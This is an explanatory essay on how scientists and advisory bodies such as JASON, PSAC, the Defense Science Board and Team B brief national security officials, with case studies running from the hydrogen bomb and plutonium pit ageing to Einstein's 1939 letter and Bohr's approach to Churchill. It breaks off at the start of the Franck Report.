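# How technical experts brief national security officials on emerging risks, and what goes wrong

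## Who advises security officials, and by what routes

National security officials often have to make decisions about technologies they cannot judge themselves. A minister deciding whether to pay for a missile defence is unlikely to know whether a radar can distinguish a warhead from a decoy, and has to rely on someone who does. This kind of advice developed during the Second World War and the early cold war, when the American and British governments turned to the physicists who had built radar and the atomic bomb. Officials now also seek advice on biology, computer security and artificial intelligence.

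Technical experts are scientists, engineers and technical organisations, including companies, whose authority comes from knowing how something works rather than from holding office. A security official is anyone in defence, intelligence, the executive or a legislature who decides or advises on national security. A briefing is a presentation, usually spoken and short, by someone who knows a subject to someone who may have to act on it.

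A risk is "emerging" when there is little past experience of it, the facts change quickly and few people understand them. The hydrogen bomb met all three conditions in the early 1950s. The physicist Richard Garwin recounts in *Experience with the President's Science Advisory Committee* (2012) that the United States exploded an 11-megaton prototype in November 1952, the Soviet Union tested a device containing fusion fuel the following August, and an American test called BRAVO gave an unexpectedly large yield in early 1954. Competent advisers were scarce. Jerrold Zacharias, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who led several of the big defence studies, recruited from a pool of around 200 people, according to Holbrow's *Scientists, security, and lessons from the cold war* (2006). Most of the scientists in these studies knew one another from wartime work, so an official seeking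 a second opinion would probably get it from a friend of the first adviser.

Scientific advice concerns how a thing works, such as how far a rocket of a given size can fly or how a toxin differs from a living germ. An intelligence estimate is an agency's formal written judgement about what is true or likely abroad, such as how many of those rockets a rival has built. The most senior American kind is the National Intelligence Estimate. Both scientific advice and intelligence estimates may deal with capability, which is what an actor or a system could do. Intention, which is what an actor plans to do or is likely to do, is much harder to measure. Before President Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969, a panel of scientists had studied the technical side for him, and he gave up toxins too after the panel asked about them. But biochemistry could not show whether the renunciation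 was sincere, and Garwin writes that the Soviet Union seems to have doubted it and kept its own programme going.

### The three routes

| Route | Who starts it | Who reviews it | What record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory panel | A government body, which sets the question | The members themselves, and often the sponsoring agency before release | A written report, sometimes secret |
| Classified briefing | An official who asks, or an agency or company with something to report | Colleagues with clearance, if anyone | Slides and notes in secure files; at best a short public summary |
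| Informal channel | Either side, by letter, friendship or private meeting | Nobody is obliged to | Whatever letters and memories survive |

Even a panel that meets in secret may leave some public trace. The Department of Defense's *Science, Technology and Innovation Board; Notice of Federal advisory Committee Meeting* (2026) lists a three-day meeting planned for that May in Huntsville, Alabama, names the chair, and gives the subject as the legal status of a missile test site on Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific. It also gives the legal ground for closing the meeting to the public, which was that classified and unclassified material were too intertwined to discuss separately. It does not include the members' conclusions.

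In practice, advisers combine these routes. In 1950 the US Navy asked Zacharias to lead a study of defences against submarines, later known as Project Hartwell. He thought the topic too narrow, so he went to Washington and, in a private meeting, persuaded the chief of naval operations to widen it to the security of overseas transport. According to Holbrow, that meeting allowed the group to recommend fast merchant ships and rebuilt harbours as well as sonar, and the navy adopted everything it proposed.

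### Clearance and classification

Officials classify information by marking it as something they may share only with approved people. The American rules come from President Obama's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which was still in force in August 2026, according to *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* from the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the system. The three levels depend on the harm that officials could reasonably expect from a leak: "damage" to national security for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret.

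A security clearance is an agency's finding that a person is eligible for access to classified information. To get access, the person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need-to-know" for the particular information. For exceptionally sensitive matters, an agency head can set up a special access programme with stricter entry requirements and few members. Garwin notes that all members of the President's Science Advisory Committee held high-level clearances, but some of its panels on space and intelligence still required special ones. These rules can prevent officials from discussing a problem with an expert who could help.

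The order also bars officials from classifying information to conceal lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment, and from classifying basic research with no clear relation to national security. They can classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced for it, so a company's private research ordinarily starts outside the classification system.

### The main bodies

The President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) dates from 1957, when President Eisenhower brought scientists into the White House after the Soviet launch of Sputnik. Its 18 members met two days a month and oversaw about a dozen specialised panels. According to *Summary of Science Advisory Organizations*, an overview from about 1974, PSAC was meant to give independent advice that could check the "sometimes self-serving recommendations" of government agencies. President Nixon abolished the committee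 in 1973.

The Defense Science Board began in 1956 as the Pentagon's own panel. According to the board's *History of the DSB*, it worked through task forces, each of which typically gave formal briefings and then a written report. In January 2026 the War Department (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, announced that it would merge the board with the Defense Innovation Board to form the Science, Technology and Innovation Board.

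JASON is a group of mostly academic scientists who spend part of each summer studying technical questions for the government. The Defense Department began funding it in 1960.

Britain has relied more on individual advisers inside government. Solly Zuckerman, already chief scientific adviser at the Ministry of Defence, became the first chief scientific adviser to the government as a whole in 1964. Today most large departments have their own chief scientific adviser, whose job is to bring scientific evidence to ministers.

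The newest bodies test AI models. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. The American counterpart, also founded in 2023, is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. A presidential order of June 2026 added classified benchmarks for advanced models, as Mullick reported in *Trump order sets AI security benchmarks* (2026).

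### From a result to a decision

Advice changes form several times before anyone acts on it. A result, such as a measurement, becomes a claim about the world. Reviewers turn the claim into a written estimate, someone condenses the estimate into a summary, someone else presents it in an oral briefing, and an official makes a decision. Most of this path is on the public record in one American case, the question of how long plutonium pits last.

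A pit is the plutonium core that triggers a nuclear weapon. Plutonium decays, which may eventually affect performance. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the US stockpile, therefore had its two design laboratories, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, study the effects of aging for five years. Their results could not fully answer the question, because plutonium was first made in the 1940s and no sample available in 2006 was much more than sixty years old.

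The laboratories had to extrapolate from their results to judge that the majority of pits for most weapons had minimum lifetimes of at least 85 years. Arms Control Wonk (2006), a blog on nuclear policy, reproduced that figure at the time. The figure leaves out which samples and which weapon were involved, and how far the laboratories extrapolated beyond the data.

JASON then reviewed the work and produced the written estimate. Its 2006 summary concluded that, as far as the ageing of plutonium was concerned, most types had "credible minimum lifetimes in excess of 100 years"; the fuller version stayed classified. The estimate is a minimum, not an expected lifetime, and it excludes anything other than plutonium ageing that might spoil a weapon. For the types that fell short, JASON noted remedies that the laboratories had proposed or begun. The review raised the figure from 85 years to 100, but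 the two do not contradict each other because both are minimums.

Others began dropping qualifications as soon as they summarised JASON's estimate. NNSA's press release gave most pit types "credible lifetimes of at least 100 years", which keeps the minimum but leaves out the restriction to plutonium ageing. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, a campaign group that opposes new pit production, also dropped "most" in its headline, *Independent Review Confirms Plutonium Pits Last A Century* (2006), though the first paragraph includes JASON's full sentence.

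An agency can also withhold an entire summary, even an unclassified one. JASON's *Plutonium Aging* (2026), a new study that Congress ordered, has an unclassified executive summary dated 25 March 2026, but the cover restricts it to NNSA and its contractors. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026) reports that an advocacy group requested the summary under the Freedom of Information Act and received a copy with the whole text blacked out. Little remains on the released pages beyond the headings and the code for the legal exemption. NNSA published the summary's text on 7 August but continued to withhold the full report, according to the Arms Control Association's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are 'Aging Slowly'*.

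JASON found that the plutonium was "aging slowly" and that the degradation did "not call into question present weapons performance", according to a newspaper report quoted in SRS Watch's *Plutonium aging in U.S. nuclear arsenal not affecting weapons' performance, study finds* (2026). But it also recommended establishing the capability to produce pits, as Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *NNSA Releases New Plutonium Life Study* notes. By October, the line at the head of an article by two critics of the production programme, Spaulding and Asplund's *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (2026), went well beyond JASON's conclusions by describing ageing pits as "a problem that elite scientists say doesn't exist".

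Oral briefings leave the least written record. The head of NNSA must brief Congress on pit ageing every two years, according to a summary of the statute by PolicyRisk, a website on US law. *Nuclear Weapons* is the public version of a classified briefing on the same research that the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, gave the House Armed Services Committee. Such a document can preserve the findings, but it is less likely to record which slide held the members' attention or what the briefer answered when somebody wanted a yes or a no. A briefer who is short of time may leave out exceptions, and one who speaks confidently may convey more certainty than the written findings do.

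Officials weigh more than the science when they make decisions, and they do not always wait for it. Congress had already required 80 new pits a year. On 11 February 2026, six weeks before the date on JASON's summary, an NNSA deputy administrator sent a memo setting Los Alamos the goal of making 60 a year by the end of 2028, as Liang reported in *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* (2026). NNSA often cites ageing as a reason for new pits, but JASON itself supported a production capability, so it is hard to call the memo a plain rejection of the science.

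An agency that commissions advice can also add material of its choosing when it passes the advice on. When NNSA sent Congress JASON's (2019) letter on pit ageing, it included responses from the laboratories and a report by another committee. NNSA said in its covering letter that these did not necessarily reflect its opinions and were included "solely for information purposes".

### Five standards for judging advice

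Advice passes through many steps, so it is more useful to ask five specific questions about it than to ask whether it was good. Did later events or evidence show that it was accurate? Was it reasonable given the evidence available at the time? Did it include the assumptions, gaps and dissents that made it uncertain? Did it reach the people who had to decide, in time and intact? Did they weigh it, whether or not they followed it?

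Most of this has a counterpart in the rules for American intelligence analysts, set out in *Analytic Standards* (2015) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The rules date from 2007, and the director approved them again in June 2023, according to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*. Analysts must make the most accurate judgements that the available information allows, explain their uncertainty, distinguish evidence from assumption, and deliver in time for someone to act. They must also make sure that readers receive the message the analyst intended. The rules don't cover how officials use the analysis, because they bind analysts and not the officials who read their work.

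When an outcome is far off, reviewers can check whether an estimate is reasonable long before anyone knows whether it is accurate. For example, JASON could immediately assess the 2006 estimates of how long plutonium pits last, though nobody will know for decades whether they were accurate.

Project Lexington, a 1948 study, shows how advice can answer a question correctly and still mislead. The Atomic Energy Commission and the air force asked whether a nuclear-powered aircraft was technically feasible. The scientists said it was, and the director would not let them look at anything else. Holbrow found nothing in their report on why such an aircraft might be impractical, apart from a dry remark that the site of any crash would be uninhabitable. The air force used the advice, and the development programme ran until 1961.

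Three years later, the air force refused to accept the report of Project Vista, a study it had paid for. Vista's members had proposed small nuclear weapons for the army to use in defending Europe, and the air force wanted the uranium and plutonium for its own bombs. Every copy of the report was destroyed or lost inside the Pentagon. Yet Holbrow lists tactical nuclear weapons for the army among Vista's outcomes, so a study's ideas may still have influence after its report is rejected.

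Every year, the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) sent officials Top Secret memos on missile defence, which explained what the army's proposed system could do and how an enemy could defeat it with countermeasures or sheer numbers. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wrote on a memo from an aide: "We must get PSAC out of strategy." Other officials did not know the advice was available. According to Garwin, Chester Cooper worked on Vietnam on the White House national security staff, in the building where PSAC met, but did not hear of the committee until he had left for another job. Three PSAC panels were working on the war while he was there.

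## Advisory panels and what makes them independent

Members of an advisory panel usually have careers elsewhere, so they can give unwelcome advice without losing their livelihoods. Officials can still influence that advice by picking the members, paying for the work, setting the question or closing the panel down. A panel is independent of an official to the extent that somebody else controls those four things, so it may be independent of one official and still depend on another.

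| Panel | Who picks the members | Who pays | Who sets the question | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) | The president | The White House | The president, his science adviser or the committee | The president |
| JASON | The existing members | Agencies that want studies, largely through a Pentagon contract | The agency, in negotiation with JASON | Nobody directly, but the Pentagon can drop the contract |
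| Defense Science Board | The secretary of defence | The Pentagon | Senior Pentagon officials, sometimes Congress | The secretary of defence |

PSAC's members chose many of their own subjects, but only as long as presidents tolerated it. Some members publicly opposed President Nixon's plans for missile defence and a supersonic airliner. Nixon abolished the committee in 1973 and needed nobody's consent to do so. Later presidents created their own science councils. President Trump established the current one by executive order in January 2025 and appointed its first members fourteen months later, according to the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026).

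### JASON and its contract

JASON's members elect their own successors, so an official who dislikes their conclusions cannot pack the group with friends. Its funding is more vulnerable. For decades the Pentagon held a standing contract under which it and other agencies could order studies one at a time. On 28 March 2019, two days before that contract ran out, the Pentagon cancelled the competition to replace it and offered to pay for a single study instead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel* quoted an official who did not know why, and the responsible office, Research and Engineering, refused to discuss it. The Pentagon told WAMC, a public radio station, that it no longer needed the group's advice, though it did not rule out consulting JASON again (Defense News, 2019).

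Without a sponsor, JASON would have run out of money at the end of April. NNSA, for which JASON had studied plutonium pits, took over the contract for a year. Members of Congress from both parties then wrote to the acting secretary of defence to ask what had happened. That December, Congress ordered the Pentagon to reach a new arrangement with JASON and expected a different office to manage it, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2019). The Federation also reported that the Pentagon complied but later requested no funding for the arrangement, so the House of Representatives added $3 million for overheads.

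In March 2021 the Pentagon gave the contract to manage JASON to MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government. The contract was worth up to $47 million and extended into 2026, according to HigherGov, a procurement website. A one-year order to manage the group, worth up to $7.0 million, began on 1 March 2026. HigherGov (2026) lists the order under Research and Engineering, the office that had dropped JASON seven years earlier. In May the Pentagon began looking for a manager for the next contract. According to its notice, reproduced in HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, JASON has about 70 members, and only university-affiliated and federally funded research centres can compete for the contract because of the "need for unbiased research".

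JASON survived because it had another customer and supporters in Congress. Choosing its own members protected its judgement, but JASON still needed customers to pay for its summer studies.

### The Pentagon's own boards

The Defense Science Board had less protection, because the secretary of defence controlled its membership as well as its budget. Secretaries of both parties have used that power. In February 2021 Lloyd Austin, President Biden's defence secretary, dismissed several hundred members of Pentagon advisory boards while his staff reviewed whether the department needed them. When Pete Hegseth merged the Defense Science Board with the Defense Innovation Board in January 2026, the War Department presented the change as a move away from "indecisive overlapping groups" and towards "speed and clarity".

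The two boards had done different work. The Defense Science Board wrote reports on particular problems, such as reforming weapons testing, while the Defense Innovation Board, founded in 2016, brought in business leaders such as Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. According to Washington Technology's *New Pentagon science-and-innovation board arrives as administration cuts research funding* (2026), the innovation board's recommendations included large-scale cloud computing and a set of ethics principles for military AI. The Pentagon adopted the principles in 2020, but a later secretary can drop a panel's advice without rebutting it. Defense One (2026) noted that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 does not mention the principles.

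Hegseth had approved 33 members for the merged board by the end of May, according to *Hegseth Expands Elite Defense Science Board With Battle-Tested Warriors and Tech Titans* (2026), an article on the conservative news site RedState. He also approved all fifteen members of a new Defense Policy Board, who are listed in sUAS News' *Department of War Establishes New Defense Policy Board* (2026). According to the U.S. Air Force, he approved fourteen members of its Scientific Advisory Board as well, all nominated by the Air Force secretary. None of this shows that he chose badly. A secretary is more likely to listen to people he trusts, and even independent advice is of little use if nobody listens to it. But when one official approves the members of several boards, agreement among the boards is weaker evidence that they are right.

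The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 limits this kind of control. It requires a committee with outside members to have a charter, give public notice of its meetings, open its meetings and records in most cases, and balance its membership fairly. Officials and their critics often disagree about which groups the act covers. On 30 September 2026 Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian, a 120-day study of future weapons led by Elon Musk, former House speaker Newt Gingrich, and Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril. Three watchdog groups sued in November. CREW, Public Citizen and POGO's *Complaint* (2026) argues that the project is an advisory committee, that it has no charter and had already met at least twice in private, and that none of its members represents concerns about the risks of relying on AI in war. It also objects to the members' financial interests.

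Before the suit, the Pentagon said that MITRE was responsible for the analysis and applied safeguards against conflicts of interest, according to The Dispute Index's *Project Meridian lawsuit* (2026). MITRE also manages JASON, whose members choose one another, but Hegseth named Meridian's leaders himself.

### Where technical advice ends

Panels differ in how far they go beyond the question they are asked. In October 1949, weeks after news of the first Soviet atomic test, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee whether the American programme was adequate and whether to pursue the hydrogen bomb. Congress had created the committee to advise on "scientific and technical matters", and the president appointed its members. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the wartime Los Alamos laboratory, chaired it. Eight of the nine members attended the meeting, and all eight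 opposed an all-out effort to build the weapon.

Their report contained several kinds of judgement, including two kinds that a physicist is better placed than a minister to make. One was a technical forecast that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. The other was about resources, since the Super would need tritium, and reactors that made tritium would make less plutonium for ordinary atomic bombs.

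The members then explained in two signed annexes why they opposed going ahead. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wrote that the Super might become "a weapon of genocide" and that the United States should never produce it. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light" and proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build one. Training in physics gave the members no special authority on what is evil or on how the Soviet government would respond to American restraint.

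If two people could agree on everything about how a device works and still disagree about a recommendation, the recommendation depends on something other than technical knowledge. The committee's timetable counts as technical advice by this test, but its "never" does not.

The members of the General Advisory Committee still had reason to state their moral objections. They knew more than almost anyone about what a hydrogen bomb would do to a city, and the commission had asked them a broad question. Project Lexington had shown the year before how a narrow question can produce a correct but misleading answer. Because the members put their moral reasons in signed annexes, a reader could accept their forecast and reject their recommendation. President Truman did roughly that on 31 January 1950, when he ordered work on the weapon to continue. But supporters of the bomb could now suspect that the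 committee's technical doubts were really moral objections.

The forecast held up, since the test came about three years later, in November 1952. However, calculations in 1950 had shown that the design the committee had in mind would probably not work, and the forecast proved right partly because a new idea in 1951 led to a successful design.

### Team B

In the 1970s the physicist Edward Teller, who had pressed hardest for the hydrogen bomb, sat on the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of prominent outsiders who reviewed intelligence for the president. The board's members believed the National Intelligence Estimates understated the growth of Soviet nuclear forces. In August 1975 its chairman proposed that President Ford order a "competitive analysis" of the same evidence. William Colby, the director of central intelligence, delayed this by suggesting that the board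 first examine an estimate already under way. A three-man committee that included Teller found weaknesses in that estimate, and in April 1976 the board repeated its request for a competitive analysis. Colby's successor, George Bush, agreed.

The main public account is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* (1978). The "A Team" consisted of the government analysts already writing that year's estimate. Team B consisted of three outside panels, one on Soviet air defence, one on missile accuracy and one, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, on Soviet objectives. All three had access to the government's data. Members of the advisory board helped form the panels and took an active part in choosing who sat on them. The two teams drafted separately, then met three times to argue over the results.

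Team B was therefore independent of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) but much less independent of the board that had asked for it. The board's preference showed in the wording of the task. Team B's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976) describes the mandate as to find out whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious, and so more threatening, than the estimates implied. A panel can answer yes to that question even when there is a better case for the opposite view.

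Pipes's panel did answer yes. It mainly accused the analysts of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought as Americans would in their place. American officials generally regarded nuclear war as mutual suicide, and the panel said the analysts had assumed that Soviet leaders did too. It also said they had trusted data from satellites and other sensors and neglected what Soviet officers wrote about strategy. The panel concluded that Soviet leaders sought superiority, believed they could fight and win a nuclear war, and might pose a relatively short-term threat that would peak between about 1980 and 1983.

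The Senate committee approved of bringing in outsiders but wrote that the make-up of this panel had "predetermined" the outcome. All its members came from one part of the range of opinion. Nobody supervised them closely, and they spent much of their effort attacking old estimates, although the agreed task was to write alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate. The committee also criticised the intelligence agencies for sending fairly junior specialists to debate well-known and articulate opponents. Someone then leaked to the press what the committee called a garbled and one-sided account of the dispute.

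The committee thought much better of the two technical panels. It found "a mutual give-and-take" between them and the analysts and said the panels had "clearly made a constructive contribution". It was praising how the panels had worked, and it expressly declined to judge whose estimates of the Soviet Union were correct.

Three senators added separate views. Gary Hart, a Democrat, called the exercise "little more than a camouflage for a political effort" to make the estimates bleaker. He pointed out that the agencies could already record dissents, and that the Defense Department had more people on the A Team than either the CIA or the State Department.

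Daniel Patrick Moynihan, also a Democrat, saw nothing odd in the choice of members. The board wanted to know why past estimates had been misleading, so he thought it reasonable to pick people who had disagreed with them, just as a review in 1962 might have picked sceptics of the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in missiles. He added that people who dislike a panel's findings will always call it unrepresentative. He thought the fair test was how well each side predicted and explained events.

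Malcolm Wallop, a Republican, objected that nobody can judge the quality of an estimate without asking whether it is true. He said analysts had first predicted that the Soviet Union would not try to match the number of American missiles, then that it was unlikely to far exceed it, and then that it would not seek decisive superiority. The first two judgements had proved wrong in turn. Team B still has defenders who make similar arguments. Decades later, the *Journal of Policy & Strategy* introduced extracts from the report by crediting Team B with changing how the CIA assessed the Soviet threat and complaining that American analysts still make some of the same mistakes.

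### What the Soviet records showed

Wallop's question became easier to answer after the cold war. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) compares American estimates of missile accuracy with Soviet figures from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry in the Communist Party's Central Committee. The usual measure of accuracy is circular error probable (CEP), the radius of the circle around the target within which half the warheads should land, so a smaller CEP means a more accurate missile.

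| Soviet missiles | American estimate of CEP | Soviet figure |
|---|---|---|
| First missiles with several separately aimed warheads, deployed from 1974 | 470 metres at first; about 400 metres after Team B | 650–700 metres |
| Upgraded versions, tested from 1977 | 220–280 metres | 350–430 metres |

The first American estimate already overstated the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and Team B's panel argued that they were even more accurate. The agencies resisted at first, but estimates after 1976 generally used the panel's lower figure for miss distance, which was further from the truth. The outside review, whose conduct the Senate committee had praised, therefore made the estimate worse. Podvig's data cannot be used to check the air defence panel's conclusions.

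Podvig does not think the change from 470 to 400 metres mattered much by itself. It became important when the Soviet Union began testing upgraded missiles in October 1977. American analysts had not expected the next generation until the early 1980s, and they apparently mistook the upgraded missiles for that generation and assumed they were as accurate as it was expected to be. One series of Soviet flight tests gave a CEP of about 400 metres.

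Errors of this size matter because the chance of destroying a missile silo depends steeply on accuracy. If an explosion within a distance r destroys the silo, the chance that one warhead lands close enough is 1 − 0.5^((r/CEP)²). For a half-megaton warhead against an American silo, r is very roughly 340 metres. With a CEP of 250 metres the chance is about 72 per cent, and with a CEP of 400 metres it is about 39 per cent. If 85 per cent of missiles work and the attacker aims two warheads at each of 1,000 silos, about 150 silos would survive the more accurate attack and about 440 the less accurate one.

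The official projections were gloomier. A 1978 estimate projected that by 1988 no more than about 17 of the 1,000 American silos would survive such an attack. A later estimate put the expected damage at 75 to 80 per cent in 1981 and about 90 per cent by the middle of the decade. Supporters of a military build-up called the coming years a "window of vulnerability", in which Moscow could exploit its advantage even without attacking.

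The analysts also overrated Soviet missile silos, which they thought could withstand pressures of 5,000 pounds per square inch or more. The strongest could withstand about 1,500, and in 1979 about 40 per cent could withstand no more than 150. This error made it look as though far more Soviet than American missiles would survive a first strike.

When Podvig reran the calculation with the Soviet figures, he found that by 1991 the Soviet force had barely reached the capability that American intelligence had reported a decade earlier. The Soviet government did not decide to develop missiles with a CEP of about 220 metres until 1983, and it deployed them from 1988. His method has limits, because he converted the CEP figures from a different Soviet measure, and the tests covered about 6,300 kilometres when the real distance to American silos was 8,000 to 9,000. Errors usually grow with range, so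 correcting for the distance would probably make the missiles look less accurate. His model of an attack is simple, but it agrees with the official projections when he uses the official assumptions.

Podvig also disputes Team B's reading of Soviet intentions. The records show heavy spending on missiles that could survive an attack and be fired afterwards, including mobile ones, and much less effort on accuracy. In 1980 the Soviet Union shelved a guided warhead that would have greatly improved its ability to hit silos. He adds that the military programmes were not benign. His evidence also does not contradict Wallop's complaint that earlier estimates of the number of missiles had been too low. The board had noticed a real run of underestimates, but this did not ensure that the next correction would be accurate.

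### The case for outside experts

The argument for bringing outsiders into intelligence estimates starts with the idea that government analysts make mistakes they are unlikely to catch themselves. The record supports this. Analysts underestimated the number of missiles for years and then overestimated how accurate missiles were, and nobody could have inferred the direction of the second error from the first.

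Outsiders must also bring something the analysts lack. Pipes's panel brought a close reading of Soviet military writing, and the Senate committee agreed that the official discussion of Soviet objectives was too brief to be useful. The case that outsiders added something is weaker on missile accuracy, because both sides worked from the same American data and the Soviet test results that could have settled the matter were in Moscow.

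Whoever commissions the panel must then choose people for what they know, not for the conclusion they are likely to reach. The objectives panel did not meet this requirement. Moynihan's reply, that a challenge needs challengers, holds if readers treat the result as the argument for one side. They then also need the other side's argument, but the board commissioned no second panel to ask whether the estimates overstated Soviet ambitions.

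The analysts should defer to better evidence, not to reputation. The Senate committee's description of the technical panels suggests a fair exchange, yet the exchange on accuracy led to a worse estimate. Good procedure probably makes a correct estimate more likely, but it cannot make up for missing data.

The final estimate is therefore closer to the truth in some cases but not in others. In 1983 another outside panel, the presidential commission under the retired general Brent Scowcroft, reported that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible, which by Podvig's account ended concern about the window of vulnerability. The commission did not have the Soviet test results either. It considered the wider question of whether an attack could disarm the United States as a whole, and most American warheads were on submarines and bombers. In 1985 American intelligence raised its estimate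 of the CEP of one of the upgraded missiles from about 220 to 390 metres.

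## Letters, private meetings and personal access

Experts sometimes approach officials directly, through letters or private meetings, instead of waiting for a panel to ask them. Sam Altman of OpenAI, for example, met US officials privately in 2017. Experts use this approach because it is quick, or because the formal route is blocked or does not exist. The informal channel has no commissioned question, peer review or right of reply, so someone who disagrees may never get to answer in front of the same official. The official hears one side, often from the person who cares most about the outcome.

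### The letter to Roosevelt

In the summer of 1939 the American government had no committee on uranium. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, feared that Germany might build an atomic bomb and went with his colleague Eugene Wigner to see Albert Einstein. Szilard had to explain to Einstein the chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split others. "I never thought of that," Einstein said, according to Not Even Past, a history website. They drafted a letter to a Belgian minister. Then Alexander Sachs, an economist who advised President Roosevelt, proposed writing to the president instead, and Szilard redrafted the letter, partly in discussion with Sachs.

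In *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt*, Einstein (1939) wrote that recent work by Enrico Fermi and Szilard led him to expect that uranium could become an important source of energy. He warned that the work might also lead to a bomb, and that one carried by boat could destroy a whole port. He noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized, and urged the government to speed up experiments.

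The letter is dated 2 August, but Sachs did not see Roosevelt until 11 October. The Library of Congress (2020) says Sachs held it back until he could get a meeting because he feared Roosevelt would overlook or misunderstand it. The Energy Department's history, published by its information office, OSTI, attributes the delay to Roosevelt's preoccupation with events in Europe. Szilard saw the delay as a sign that Roosevelt was not taking the danger seriously.

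Sachs read Einstein's letter aloud to Roosevelt and added his own comments on what the research could mean in German hands. The letter began by discussing a source of energy, but Roosevelt focused on the threat of a German bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, he replied, "What you are after is to see the Nazis don't blow us up," and told an aide that this required action.

Eight days later Roosevelt (1939), in *President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein*, wrote that he had set up a board under the head of the Bureau of Standards, with army and navy members, and that Sachs would work with it. Szilard, Wigner and Edward Teller attended its first meeting on 21 October, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the government's 1945 history of the project. By November the board had recommended buying uranium oxide and paying for more experiments. Sachs still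 had private access to Roosevelt. In an April 1940 letter, which survives among Szilard's papers, Roosevelt thanked Sachs for passing on more information from Einstein and asked for another meeting.

Einstein was right that a bomb was possible. The fear that Germany might build one was reasonable given the evidence in 1939, but German scientists never came close.

### The British reports in a safe

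Within two years Roosevelt's committee had become an obstacle. In Britain, a group of physicists called the MAUD Committee had been studying the bomb since the spring of 1940. They found that uranium-235, the rarer form of the metal, could explode if it was pure enough. They estimated its critical mass, the smallest amount that sustains a chain reaction, at ten kilograms. An aircraft could carry that, so the bomb would not have to be delivered by boat, as Einstein had suggested it might.

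The British sent their minutes and reports to Lyman Briggs, the chairman of the American committee, and heard almost nothing back. In late August 1941 Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist working in Britain, flew to the United States, officially to discuss radar. The Nuclear Museum's *The Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* quotes his recollection of finding that Briggs had "put the reports in his safe" without showing them to his committee. Oliphant spoke to the committee himself and then to Ernest Lawrence, a leading American physicist. The message went through Lawrence to Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's new wartime research office.

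That is Oliphant's version, and it gives him slightly too much credit. OSTI's *The MAUD Report* records that Bush had received a draft in July through his organisation's London office, days after a disappointing review by the National Academy of Sciences. The findings had therefore already reached the official who mattered through formal channels. Oliphant seems to have added urgency and some influential American allies. His visit was also less risky than most private lobbying, because a committee had already worked through the physics and Bush could read the result himself.

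### Bohr and Churchill

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr joined the bomb project after escaping from occupied Denmark. He argued for international control of atomic weapons after the war, with scientists free to exchange information. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes on his blog, Restricted Data, that Bohr had some success with Roosevelt and none with Winston Churchill, the British prime minister.

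Bohr met Churchill in May 1944 but could not persuade him. With Churchill's permission, he then wrote to him. *Bohr Letter to Churchill* (Bohr, 1944) described the project's progress and warned of how the weapon would change relations between countries. In September, Churchill and Roosevelt met at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home in New York State, and agreed a short memo, reproduced in *The Roosevelt-Churchill ”Tube Alloys” Deal*. They rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb. They also ordered enquiries into Bohr to make sure he was responsible for "no leakage of information particularly to the Russians".

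The private meeting ended with the adviser under suspicion. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, historians at the US State Department found hardly any official papers on the talks, so nobody can now reconstruct how the two leaders weighed his argument. Roosevelt had earlier been sympathetic but had not committed himself to anything.

Soviet officials later tried to get information from Bohr. A 1945 memo to Stalin, published by the Wilson Center, describes sending people to Copenhagen to contact him under the pretence of looking for looted equipment. Bohr gave one visitor only "some atomic generalities", according to Physics World's *Secret files reveal plan to kidnap Bohr*. His ideas had more influence on other scientists, including J. Robert Oppenheimer, who helped write an American plan for international control in 1946.

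Bohr's case was harder to make than Einstein's because Roosevelt could fund experiments to test whether uranium would sustain a chain reaction, but Churchill could not test by experiment how Stalin would respond to an offer.

### The Franck Report

A year later some scientists in Chicago made a similar argument in writing. Secretary of War Henry Stimson had set up the Interim Committee to consider the bomb, and Arthur Compton, who oversaw the scientists' laboratory, was one of the physicists on the Scientific Panel that advised it. On 2 June 1945 Compton briefed his staff on the committee's thinking. According to *The Manhattan Project*, an online history, the briefing prompted seven of them, chaired by James Franck, to write their own report.

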